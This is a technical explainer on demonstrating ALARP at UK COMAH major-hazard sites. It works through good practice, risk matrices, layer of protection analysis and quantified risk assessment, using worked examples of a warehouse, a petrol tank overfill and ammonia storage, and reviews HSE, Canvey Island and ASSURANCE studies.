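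In its withdrawn ALARP circular, HSE accepted good practice as sufficient only if the societal risk was broadly acceptable, allowing for uncertainty, and no person or group faced a relatively high individual risk that was not ALARP.

The condition on societal risk excludes sites where an accident could kill many people, even if each person's risk is tiny. An operator who wants to avoid calculating accident frequencies may therefore still need a rough estimate of one for a screening tool such as ARICOMAH, to show that the site qualifies.

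The condition on individual risk protects small groups whose risk adds little to the site total. HSE considers workers and the public separately, and the risk to each must be ALARP. For example, an operator might replace a bulk tank with drums to reduce the amount of a substance on site. This would make the neighbours safer but put the workers who change the drums in more danger. The operator has to take that into account before deciding that the change is worthwhile. HSE also requires every safety report to show that the operator has assessed the risks to occupied buildings.

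These conditions probably still describe HSE's approach, even though it has withdrawn the circular. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. Under the COMAH Competent Authority's guidance on environmental accidents, an operator may also need nothing beyond good practice if the risk is broadly acceptable.

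Good practice is still important at more dangerous sites, but it may not be enough. HSE may require additional measures where an accident could harm many people at once and the relevant standard does not fully cover the circumstances. If the potential consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that a failure is improbable. An operator therefore cannot justify poor engineering with a low calculated frequency.

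### Standards written to protect workers

A site can meet every relevant standard and still put its neighbours at unnecessary risk. HSE says that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Many workplace precautions depend on people being trained, hearing an alarm, putting on a respirator and leaving by a marked route, so they do not protect someone asleep in a house downwind.

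An operator relying on such a standard may have to explain why following it also makes the off-site risk ALARP. In HSG71, its standard for chemical warehouses, HSE says sites covered by COMAH may need supplementary measures to reach ALARP. For example, an operator might follow HSG71 on separating incompatible chemicals and still have to consider for itself whether smoke from a fire would reach a school.

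Standards for individual equipment can also omit dangers that arise when a company combines the equipment. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* requires designers of complex or high-hazard facilities to consider the whole facility's risk to workers and the public, because combining separate systems can increase that risk. A warehouse and an LPG tank might each meet their own standard but stand close enough for a fire at one to spread to the other.

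### A chemical warehouse

HSE's warehouse guide divides its criteria for a safety report into top-level criteria and more detailed sub-criteria. The assessor must apply all the top-level criteria, but applies the sub-criteria in proportion to the hazard. For a rural warehouse that stores packaged pesticides but no explosive substances, and has few neighbours, the assessor might apply the top-level criteria as follows.

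| What the operator must do | How the assessor applies the criterion |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses risk assessment to choose safety measures | Fully, but the operator can rely on standards and reasoned argument |
| Identify all major accidents and choose a representative set | Fully, but a checklist is an acceptable method |
| Estimate the likelihood of each accident or describe the conditions for it | Lightly on numbers, but the operator must give supporting reasons |
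| Identify safety-critical events and analyse sequences of failures | Very lightly, because most major accidents consist of a fire that starts and then spreads |
| Assess the consequences | Fully, with calculations |
| Show that the risks are ALARP | Fully, including an account of further measures |

Identifying hazards is fairly simple because most causes of fire are common to all warehouses. HSE thinks HAZOP is probably unsuitable and lets the operator work through a list. On-site causes include overloaded cables, faulty fork-lift trucks, welding, smoking and arson, and off-site causes include floods, lightning and aircraft. The list must also cover any diesel or LPG stored outside the building. If the assessor finds a scenario the operator overlooked, the report is deficient, and how serious the omission is depends on the harm the accident could do to the public.

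The guide is less consistent about likelihood. Its introduction says the simplest assessments may not need to quantify probabilities, but a later passage tells assessors to expect a frequency for each sequence of events. The guide also says an operator can avoid predicting frequencies by showing that its safeguards make the conditions for an accident very unlikely, but that only intrinsically safe systems can pass this test. Few warehouses could pass it, because they depend on people and equipment that sometimes fail.

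The operator probably has to give a reasoned estimate of likelihood, which may be in words or based on historical data. HSE does not expect figures for smoking or arson, which it considers almost impossible to quantify. But it does not accept a statement, without justification, that an accident has a probability below 1 in a million, and an operator who does not address the probability of fire at all fails the criteria.

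Suppose the warehouse covers 5,000 square metres, or 0.005 square kilometres. The guide gives a background rate of 5 aircraft crashes per million square kilometres a year for the parts of Britain with the fewest crashes, so an aircraft would hit the building about once in 40 million years. Lightning strikes each square kilometre between 0.1 and 0.6 times a year, so it would strike the building about once in 330 to 2,000 years. The operator can therefore deal with aircraft by quoting the background rate, but should describe its lightning protection properly.

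The assessor applies the criterion on consequences in full. The operator must assume that the warehouse holds its maximum toxic stock and that the fire starts among the most toxic substances. It should also assume that 10 per cent of the toxic stock enters the smoke and that all the chlorine in the burning chemicals turns into hydrogen chloride, unless it can justify a milder assumption. HSE expects most chemical warehouses to have a hazard range between 100 metres and 1 kilometre, and asks assessors to look carefully at any range outside these limits. If the smoke would not significantly affect anyone beyond the boundary, even when the operator assumes that it stays near the ground, the report can describe the modelling briefly.

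The operator would have more reason to assess the warehouse in depth if it predicted a significant number of casualties off site. If the same building stood on the edge of a town, the operator might have to show with numbers that the individual or societal risk was tolerable. If it began storing sodium chlorate or organic peroxides, it would also have to consider every way an explosion could start. It would need a specific calculation of the aircraft risk if there were an airfield within 15 kilometres. The operator should also consider nearby places where crowds gather, such as a football ground or a Sunday market, and any houses that developers may build closer to the site.

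### Where no standard exists

Some plants are too new or unusual to have a standard. For these, the COMAH Competent Authority quotes HSE's advice to look first at good practice for a similar process and check whether the operator can transfer or adapt it to give at least the same protection. For example, an industry with no guidance on secondary containment (the walls and basins that catch a spill) may be able to use the general guide from the construction research body CIRIA or the standards that followed Buncefield.

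An operator that applies good practice written for a different case has to show that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Suppose a company stores a new liquid that burns like petrol but gives off a highly toxic gas in a fire. It could use the petrol industry's rules on overfilling and spills, because those accidents would happen in much the same way. Those rules would not cover how far the toxic smoke might travel or who would need protection from it.

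If no suitable standard exists, the operator may have to argue from first principles, working out how the plant could fail, what harm would follow and which measures would prevent it. The competent authority requires the operator to justify this approach thoroughly. HSE normally expects a method such as HAZOP for new, novel plant, and where there is no historical record of failures, the operator must discuss how uncertain its failure probabilities are. A novel plant may need a deeper assessment than a familiar one that could kill as many people, because the operator has less experience to rely on.

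An operator can also use its own approach instead of an existing standard. HSE then seeks assurance that the risks are no greater than they would have been under good practice. This allows for better ideas, but the operator has to do analysis that it could have avoided by following the standard.

### What more can I do?

The main objection to this kind of assessment is that checking compliance can replace thinking about the particular site. A consultant could match each tank and valve to a published standard without asking whether the standard was written with such a site in mind. The assessment might look thorough but miss a cheap improvement or an unusual danger.

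HSE treats good practice as the minimum and makes the operator ask two further questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The order matters because the operator has to list possible improvements before considering whether they cost too much. HSE says in the circular that there will be nothing more an operator could do, short of shutting the plant down completely, in only a minority of cases. An operator that answers "nothing" to the first question has therefore probably not looked hard enough.

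HSE's warehouse guide suggests, for example, that the operator could stop charging fork-lift trucks indoors, remove electrical circuits other than lighting, store pallets outside, install smoke alarms, or build a low wall around part of the site. The operator could also replace shrink wrapping, which needs heat, with stretch wrapping, which does not. The LPG guide adds a useful test of whether any single failure could cause a major accident. If a tank could overfill because one level indicator failed, for instance, HSE would look for a second indicator, an alarm or a procedure to prevent it.

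Under the second question, the operator must adopt any measure that looks reasonable on engineering grounds unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At a simple site the operator may be able to show this in words, but a site with higher risks may need a cost-benefit analysis.

These questions answer the objection well in principle, but they carry least weight at the sites that use qualitative assessment. HSE assumes in the circular that when the risk is broadly acceptable and the operator follows good practice, further measures are not reasonably practicable, although the operator should at least consider any that are obvious and cheap. Under the warehouse guide, which is stricter, even an operator making a qualitative case must decide whether anything more is reasonably practicable before claiming that its risks are ALARP. The most sensible reading is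 that every operator should ask what more it could do, but one with a very low risk can give short reasons for doing no more.

The questions also depend on someone thinking of the right measure. According to HSE, the risks are ALARP if neither the operator nor the inspectors can identify a further measure that looks reasonable. Risks could therefore be judged ALARP only because nobody thought of a reasonable measure, which may be why HSE commissioned a database of risk reduction measures to help its assessors.

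An operator with a long list of possible improvements also has to decide which accidents to tackle first. HSE points out that, without numbers, it is hard to rank a small accident of "medium likelihood" against a much deadlier one of "very low likelihood".

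## Semi-quantitative assessment with risk matrices and layers of protection

Operators mainly use two tools for semi-quantitative assessment. A risk matrix sorts accidents into broad bands of frequency and severity. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) takes one accident and estimates how often it would get past all the safeguards.

### Building a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that plots severity against frequency. *The Ongoing Challenge of Demonstrating ALARP in COMAH Safety Reports* (Ellis, 2003) describes one that the consultancy ABB Eutech developed for operators with a long list of accidents to assess.

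A process safety specialist leads a team of technical, operating and maintenance staff from the plant. The team uses a chart of prompts, such as overfilling, corrosion and vehicle impact, to identify ways a dangerous substance could escape. For each escape, it judges the worst credible harm, giving credit only for passive protection such as a bund, and picks a severity from 1 to 5. For people on the site, level 1 means minor injuries, level 3 one or a few major injuries, level 4 one or a few deaths, and level 5 many deaths. Levels 3 to 5 count as major accidents. If people could die, the team generally uses a computer model to calculate how far the danger would extend.

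The team then chooses one of seven frequency bands, each covering a factor of ten. A short description of each band helps people who are not used to thinking in powers of ten. The last two columns of the table apply HSE's individual risk limits to an accident that kills one person, assuming that person is always within reach of the accident.

| Band | Frequency per year | Description for the team | One member of the public killed | One worker killed |
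|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | 1 in 10 to 1 | Has happened during the plant's life | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| B, probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Could happen in the plant's remaining life | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| C, occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Not expected in the plant's remaining life | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| D, remote | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Has happened elsewhere with similar technology | Unacceptable | Tolerable if ALARP |
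| E, improbable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | More than one safeguard would have to fail | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP |
| F, very unlikely | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Several safeguards would have to fail | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP |
| G, extremely unlikely | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Very unlikely, and few people are nearby | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

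HSE's limits are powers of ten, so they fall exactly on the edges of the bands. This makes it easy to calibrate the matrix, that is, to mark each cell with its region of risk. ABB Eutech also split the tolerable region in two, so that an operator who rejects a measure because of its cost has to show gross disproportion only in the upper part.

### A tanker that drives away

Ellis applies the matrix to a chemical site near housing, where road tankers deliver liquid sulphur dioxide, which gives off a toxic gas. A driver might pull away with the hose still connected and tear it open. The team rated this accident catastrophic because its modelling showed that people several hundred metres away, well outside the site, would have a 1 per cent chance of dying.

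Similar accidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, so the team first placed the accident in the "remote" likelihood band. The site had gates that operators were supposed to keep shut during unloading, and an emergency system for isolating the tanker. The team judged that these made the accident ten times less likely and moved it down to "improbable". The risk was then in the upper part of the tolerable region, so the operator had to look for further measures.

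An industry code listed five protections against tankers driving away, and the site had none of them. The team chose an interlock that keeps the barriers closed while the hose is in use. A later assessment added the simpler precaution of taking the driver's keys during unloading.

The team used its judgement to move the accident from "remote" to "improbable". Had it stayed at "remote", it would have been above HSE's limit for the public. Ellis reports that teams found frequency far harder to judge than severity, so a whole band of credit for gates and a shut-down system seems rather generous. The error would probably not have mattered much, because the interlock was cheap and worth fitting in either band.

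The matrix also helps an operator decide where to focus its effort. Asking what more the operator could do about every accident on a large site would be a huge task, so Ellis recommends asking this in detail only about safety-critical events, meaning the most frequent accidents in each severity band and any with very high consequences.

Much of the value of a risk matrix assessment comes from the table behind the matrix, which records each accident's causes, consequences, safeguards and frequency. HSE rejected about 35 per cent of an early batch of safety reports, mainly because operators had not linked their accidents to the measures meant to prevent them.

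### Ten scenarios that each pass

HSE's limits apply to a person's total risk from a site, but a matrix shows each accident separately. Suppose ten accidents could each kill the person in the nearest house, and each has a frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year. All ten fall in the "improbable" band, at a fifth of the limit for the public. If the accidents are independent, their frequencies add up to 2 in 10,000 a year, so the total risk is twice the limit even though the matrix would show each accident as tolerable.

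The same thing can happen at the lower boundary. If ten possible accidents each exposed the person to a risk of 5 in 10 million a year, each risk would be broadly acceptable, but the total would be 5 in a million a year, which is well inside the tolerable region. An operator that looked at them one by one might conclude that it only had to follow good practice.

The simplest remedy is to add the frequencies of all the accidents that could harm the same person. If this is too much work for a routine decision, the operator can give each accident a share of the limit. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that operators often divide individual risk limits by 10, assuming that a person may face ten hazards at once. That would reduce the public limit to 1 in 100,000 for each accident, and all ten of the accidents above would fail.

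The divisor should reflect the number of accidents at the site. In the authority's example, a site has 20 possible environmental accidents of the same severity. The upper limit for each falls from 1 in 10,000 a year to 5 in a million, and the lower from 1 in a million to 5 in 100 million. If an accident exceeds its share, the operator should add up the site's risks properly. The total may still be within the limit, because the other accidents may be well below their shares.

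Adding up the frequencies also prevents operators from making a risk look lower, deliberately or by accident, by splitting one event into several. If an operator enters one tank fire as five separate fires, one for each cause, each appears on the matrix at a lower frequency than the single fire would, although nothing at the site has changed.

### Cox's criticism and the replies

The best-known formal criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

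Both problems arise with ABB Eutech's bands. An accident that kills three people with a frequency of 9 in 100,000 a year and one that kills one person with a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 a year both fall in the cell for "one or few" deaths and "improbable". The first causes about 25 times as many expected deaths per year. If the first accident's frequency fell to 9 in a million a year, it would move down to "very unlikely" and rank below the second, but it would still cause about two and a half times as many deaths on average.

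Cox also showed that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is a problem for major hazards, because the deadliest accidents are usually the rarest. A matrix's performance depends on where the risks lie and where the bands are drawn, so not every matrix will necessarily perform this badly.

Some of the replies tried to improve the matrix. Levine, in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), argued for logarithmic scales, in which each band covers a fixed ratio, such as a factor of ten. Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), accepted that matrices have weaknesses and suggested better ways to design them and an alternative diagram with continuous scales. The examples above show that logarithmic scales do not remove the problem, since ABB Eutech's frequency bands were already logarithmic.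 Even if both scales use tenfold bands, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 100.

Cox's argument matters most when an operator uses a matrix to rank accidents in neighbouring cells or to divide a safety budget between them. It matters less when the operator uses the matrix only as a first sort and then studies the accidents near a boundary more carefully. A company that already has frequency estimates would do better to plot them directly, because banding loses information.

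### Independent layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) helps teams estimate frequency, the part of the matrix they find hardest. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as an operator's mistake or an instrument failure, and estimates how often it happens. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard does not work when needed. This probability is 0.1 for a safeguard that fails one time in ten.

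Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, set out four criteria for a layer of protection from BS EN 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. A layer must be designed to prevent or limit a specific hazardous event. It must share no fault with any other layer the analyst counts and must be independent of the initiating event. It must be dependable, and the operator must be able to check it regularly, for example by testing it.

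A layer also has to be complete. An alarm alone does not stop petrol flowing into a tank, so the layer includes the level sensor, the alarm, the person who responds and the valve or pump that stops the flow. The layer works only if the equipment and the person both succeed. If each fails independently one time in ten, both succeed 81 per cent of the time, so the layer's probability of failure on demand is 0.19, almost twice the figure for either part.

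The standard limits the credit an analyst can claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not built to the standard's requirements for safety systems. When the control system's failure is the initiating event, the analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure about every eleven years. The analyst can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk when the system is a layer of protection.

Finally, the analyst multiplies by the probabilities of the other conditions needed for harm, such as ignition and someone being nearby. Engineers call these probabilities conditional modifiers.

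### Overfilling a petrol tank

Suppose an operator miscalculates the space left in a petrol tank and starts too large a delivery, which happens 0.1 times a year. The first layer of protection is an alarm and an operator who stops the delivery, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. The second is an automatic trip that closes the inlet valve, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If petrol overflows, the chance that the vapour ignites is 0.1, and the chance that someone is close enough to be killed is 0.5.

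| Step | Value | Frequency with independent layers | Frequency with a shared sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery is too large | 0.1 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Alarm and response fail | 0.1 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10 years (no credit) |
| Automatic trip fails | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Vapour ignites | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Someone is present | 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years |

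If the layers are independent, the frequency of a fatal accident is 5 in a million a year. If the alarm and the trip use the same level sensor, a stuck sensor disables both. The analyst can then count only one of them, here the trip, and the frequency rises to 5 in 100,000 a year. The COMAH Competent Authority gives this arrangement as its example of a common mistake. It points out that a single sensor is cheaper and easier to install because the tank needs only one opening.

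Giving no credit for the alarm is somewhat pessimistic. Suppose the sensor accounts for half of the trip's failures, so its probability of failure is 0.005. The alarm can still help when another part of the trip fails, so the chance of both layers failing is about 0.0055, between the 0.001 for fully independent layers and the 0.01 for the trip alone. To use that figure, the analyst would have to model the shared sensor explicitly, which goes beyond simple LOPA. The rule can also be too generous, because a trip with an unreliable sensor would not achieve 0.01.

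The operator compares the result with a target to find out how much more protection the tank needs. If the target is 1 in a million a year, the independent design needs another layer that fails no more than one time in five, and the design with the shared sensor needs one that fails no more than one time in 50. Engineers grade automatic safety systems by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001. The shared sensor therefore raises the requirement from a layer below SIL 1 to a SIL 1 system.

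This calculation covers only one initiating event. A full LOPA has a line for each, and the analyst adds up their frequencies. The authority's template for a petrol tank has five lines, with a total of about 4.3 in 100,000 a year before the operator adds a new safety system. One line contributes 93 per cent of the total, so the operator would achieve little by working on the other four.

### What operators' studies looked like

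HSE gave its research arm, the Health and Safety Laboratory, 15 of the LOPA studies that fuel companies carried out after the Buncefield explosion. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven of them in detail and tabulates figures from all 15.

The most common fault was that companies took failure rates from tables in BS EN 61511 without showing that the rates suited the site. The analysts did not explain in any of the studies how they had searched for initiating events, so the reviewers could not tell whether any were missing. Only one study included a test of how its conclusions would change if an assumption were wrong, and that test varied a single number.

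Several studies produced very low frequencies by dividing an event into small steps and treating the steps as independent. One considered the chance that a ship would arrive with too much ethanol. It multiplied 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 for excess fuel on the ship, 0.001 for a mistake by the person checking the quantity, and 0.1 for a failure by the operator watching the tank. The result was one event in about 700,000 years. The reviewers concluded that the study's event frequencies were too low, and suspected that it had counted the operator's monitoring a second time as a protection layer.

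Another company counted failure of its tank gauge as an initiating event and then claimed credit for alarms that depended on the same gauge. It also multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, which together reduced the estimate tenfold. The reviewers rejected both factors. Other studies counted low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody would be near the tank and then to argue that an explosion would be unlikely to kill anyone.

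The final frequencies, with existing protection in place, ranged from about 2 in 100 million a year to about 2 in 1,000, a factor of roughly 100,000. Nine of the 15 lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The sites handled different liquids, received different numbers of deliveries and had different safeguards, so the spread does not measure error. But some of the figures cannot be right, because one study's frequency is higher after protection than before it and another study has a probability of 10. Chambers and colleagues took the studies at face value and did not endorse their data, and the reviewers may have introduced some of these errors when they compiled the tables.

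The studies' recommendations were better than their calculations. Eleven of the 15 proposed an automatic safety system with a SIL rating, which the reviewers thought was a good position given the problems they had found. A flawed LOPA can still lead to a sensible decision if the analyst responds to a gap by adding protection. The danger is greater when a study concludes that no more protection is needed, as three did.

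In 2009 a joint group of industry and regulators published guidance on LOPA for tank overfills in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The competent authority then asked the 50 British sites with relevant tanks for new studies. Chambers and Pearson found that some of these studies were better, particularly in the evidence they gave, but many of the old problems remained.

One new study assigned an error probability of 0.001 to each of two operators checking the level in a tank, then multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would be wrong. People who work together often make related mistakes, for instance because the second trusts the first, so the second check may add little. HSE's human factors experts also considered 0.001 very low even for one operator and wanted strong evidence for it. An engineer at one company admitted that he did not know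 where its error probabilities had come from, only that the company had always used them.

### When the middle depth is no longer enough

Ellis interprets HSE's guidance to mean that semi-quantitative assessment suits most of the tolerable region, but that operators should use QRA near the top. An accident's position on the matrix is therefore the first guide to whether the operator needs to assess it in more depth, though an accident well inside the region may also need more work.

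One reason is the number of people it could kill. ABB Eutech's matrix has no cell above "many" deaths, and Ellis says that it does not distinguish an accident that kills one or a few people off site from one that kills tens. He accepts that matrices deal only with individual risk and recommends a more detailed quantified method for the most severe accidents. Operators can underestimate the number of deaths by drawing the danger area too small. Chambers and Pearson recommend assuming that a Buncefield-type explosion could kill people outdoors within 250 metres of the tank, and people in ordinary buildings within 400 metres. Correcting some operators' studies to use these distances raised the number of possible deaths enough to make societal risk relevant.

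Another sign is a conclusion that depends on a number nobody knows well. The 15 fuel storage studies used ignition probabilities from 0.03 to 0.9. In the overfill example with independent layers, that range gives results from 1.5 to 45 in a million a year. With the shared sensor and an ignition probability of 0.9, the result is 4.5 in 10,000 a year, which is above HSE's limit for a member of the public who is always within reach. The operator can stop there if it would make the same decision across the whole range. Otherwise, it needs better evidence about ignition or a design that does not depend on it.

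An accident can also be too complicated to assess with a single chain of multiplication. Safeguards may share power supplies, valves or operators, and a release may have several outcomes depending on whether it ignites at once, ignites later or disperses. Ellis warns that teams tend to plot only the worst outcome to keep the matrix readable, which can give a distorted picture of the site. The operator then needs a method that follows each outcome separately and handles shared faults explicitly.

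The operator should also use a more detailed method when the total risk for the site is close to a limit, even if the risk from each accident is well within limits on its own. However, a more detailed method will not correct poor data. If an analyst uses an unsupported human error rate of 0.001 in a full QRA, the result will be more detailed but have the same weakness.

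## Quantified risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis

In a quantified risk assessment (QRA), the analyst estimates the deaths each important accident could cause and adds up the results. Unlike a risk matrix, this gives an estimate of the total risk, which the operator can compare with HSE's limits and use to work out what a further safety measure is worth.

### One ammonia tank, step by step

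Suppose a site stores ammonia, a toxic gas, as a liquid under pressure in a 100-tonne tank. The nearest house is 600 metres away, at the edge of a housing estate. The frequencies and casualty figures below are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

The analyst first lists the ways the ammonia could escape and estimates how often each would happen. Few companies have had a tank burst, so analysts mostly rely on generic failure rates drawn from many sites. HSE's collection, *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Land Use Planning*, has separate entries for chlorine vessels, LPG vessels, valves, pumps and hoses. A published rate applies only to comparable equipment. Under HSE's guide for highly flammable liquids, for example, an operator can claim the general failure rate for a flexible hose only if it inspects and maintains its hoses to the same standard as the sites that supplied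 the data. In the ammonia example, the tank bursts 4 times in a million years and a pipe connected to it breaks 100 times.

When a failure needs several things to go wrong together, the analyst can draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident to the combinations of equipment faults and human mistakes that would cause it. Many operators simplify this by multiplying three numbers, one each for the initiating event, the control system and the person in charge. HSE warns that this can underestimate the risk, because a control system may have a dozen ways to fail, and their probabilities usually have to be added together.

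The next step is to calculate how much ammonia gets out. If the tank bursts, all 100 tonnes escape at once. For a hole in the pipe close to the tank, the analyst can use Bernoulli's equation for a liquid under pressure:

release rate = C × A × √(2 × ρ × P)

Here A is the area of the hole, ρ the density of the liquid and P its pressure above atmospheric. C is the discharge coefficient, which allows for friction and the narrowing of the jet. With a 50-millimetre hole, a density of 610 kilograms per cubic metre, a pressure of 7 bar and a coefficient of 0.6, the rate is about 34 kilograms a second. An emergency valve that closes after one minute would limit the release to 2 tonnes, compared with 41 tonnes if the flow continues for 20 minutes. HSE considers an analysis optimistic if it leaves out releases of 20 minutes or more by assuming that someone will have closed a valve by then.

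Ammonia boils at −33 °C, so on a mild day between a sixth and a fifth of the escaping liquid turns to vapour immediately. The rest becomes airborne droplets or a pool that evaporates more slowly. A dispersion model calculates how far the cloud travels and how quickly it thins in a breeze and in a light wind. For a flammable substance, the analyst would also estimate the chance of ignition and calculate the heat or blast at each distance.

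The analyst then needs a harm criterion to convert exposure into a chance of death. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives one from the French planning system, in which exposure to 6,200 parts per million of ammonia for 30 minutes kills 1 per cent of the people exposed. A formula called a probit function extends this to other concentrations and times.

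An event tree combines these steps, working forwards from the release. The pipe breaks 100 times in a million years, and the emergency valve fails to close one time in ten, so 10 of the releases are long. The wind is light a fifth of the time and, whether light or not, blows towards the estate a quarter of the time. A long release therefore drifts towards the estate in a light wind 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 times in a million years. The analyst calculates the other branches in the same way.

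| Outcome, with the wind towards the estate | Frequency per million years | Chance of death at the nearest house | Deaths on the estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts, breeze | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Tank bursts, light wind | 0.2 | 1 | 400 |
| Long pipe release, breeze | 2.0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Long pipe release, light wind | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 |

To find the individual risk at the house, the analyst multiplies each frequency by the chance of death there and adds the results: 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2 in a million a year. This is the risk to someone who is there 24 hours a day, and is just above the broadly acceptable boundary.

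The FN curve comes from the last column. Accidents that kill 400 people happen 0.2 times in a million years. Adding the frequency of each less deadly outcome in turn gives 0.7 for 100 or more deaths, 1.5 for 40 or more and 3.5 for 5 or more. Multiplying each outcome's own frequency by its deaths and adding the results gives a potential loss of life (PLL) of 172 deaths per million years.

A site with ten such tanks, all in use and the same distance from the houses, would have ten times these risks. The individual risk would be 12 in a million a year and the PLL 1,720, so both would fall within the tolerable region defined in HSE's withdrawn COMAH circular. An accident that kills 50 or more people would happen 7 times in a million years, compared with HSE's limit of 200.

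The same calculated risk looks much worse under the Dutch criterion that Lauridsen and colleagues record. That criterion sets the highest acceptable frequency at 1 in 1,000 a year divided by the square of the number of deaths. For 400 deaths, the limit is about 6 in a billion a year, and the ten tanks exceed it by a factor of 320.

### How much of the calculation a site needs

The operator of the ten tanks has calculated four points on an FN curve and the risk at one house. It could stop there, because these may be all it needs to decide whether to fit better emergency valves. Full risk contours would require repeating the calculation for many places and every wind direction. They would help a council decide where to allow new houses, but might add little to the decision about valves.

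HSE does not insist on full contours and curves, and its guide suggests where an operator can save effort. For example, an operator can leave out releases through holes smaller than 10 millimetres if none could hurt anyone on or off the site. The exception is a small leak into a confined space, which might explode and set off a larger accident.

The operator should put the saved effort into the accidents that could kill many people off site. HSE expects a more reliable frequency for the sudden failure of a tank than for a corrosion leak that could affect only a few workers. Human error also deserves attention, because HSE attributes up to 80 per cent of industrial accidents, and half of the accidents at highly automated oil refineries, to human failures. Where a fault tree contains an error probability, the assessor checks whether the result depends heavily on it.

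### Canvey Island and the reliability of the numbers

An operator cannot check a predicted frequency of 4 in a million years by observation, so the main evidence on the reliability of QRA comes from repeated studies of the same place. Britain's earliest example is Canvey Island. HSE's 1978 study added up the risks from several companies' sites and a proposed refinery, when there were no agreed risk criteria for major hazards.

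The second Canvey study's estimates were about 20 times lower than the first's. If the same factor applied to the person at greatest risk, the first study would have put that person's risk at about 7 in 10,000 a year, which is above today's limit for the public, while the second study's estimate is below it. HSE's summary does not separate the effect of safer plants from that of better methods, so the size of the first study's error cannot be worked out from the Canvey results, although the change in method clearly affected the estimates. This makes HSE's refusal to commit to a numerical level of acceptable risk look more reasonable than its critics allowed.

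### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001, was a more direct test. Seven teams from different European countries, one of them from HSE, assessed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading bay for trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. Each team then used its own methods to assess the accidents it had identified and a common list of eleven.

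Six of the teams calculated frequencies, and Lauridsen and colleagues found that the highest estimate for an accident could be over 10,000 times the lowest. Much of this difference came from a misunderstanding about the plant. One team assumed that a large pipe was 10 metres long, while others assumed 800 or 900. The teams also disagreed about how many hours a year the pipe was in use. The organisers therefore specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates.

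| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

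Lauridsen and colleagues' results show a remaining spread above a factor of 100 for four of the eleven accidents, and the spread for the truck's tank became much wider. Their description of the spread as a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck's loading arm is therefore somewhat generous. For the loading arm, one team had broken the accident into four causes, only one of which had published failure data. It guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its answer.

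The second round is probably the better guide to an ordinary QRA, since an operator knows how long its own pipes are. The remaining disagreements would be harder to resolve. The teams chose different databases, picked different numbers from the same database, and included different causes of failure. Two of the databases the project listed were the Canvey reports, by then about 20 years old. Agreement would not have proved the teams right, because they might all have used the same unsuitable figure.

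The teams also disagreed about how far an accident would reach. For a burst pressurised tank in a light wind, the estimated distance to a concentration of 6,200 parts per million ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so the largest danger area was about 44 times the smallest. Only three of the six estimates were within 50 per cent of the average, the margin that HSE generally allows around its own predictions.

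Some of these differences arose because the teams interpreted terms differently. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the tank vanished and released everything into the air. Others assumed the inner tank failed but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed 40 per cent of the roof broke. Other differences reflected gaps in scientific knowledge. When ammonia spills on water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the evaporated share ranged from 8 to 60 per cent.

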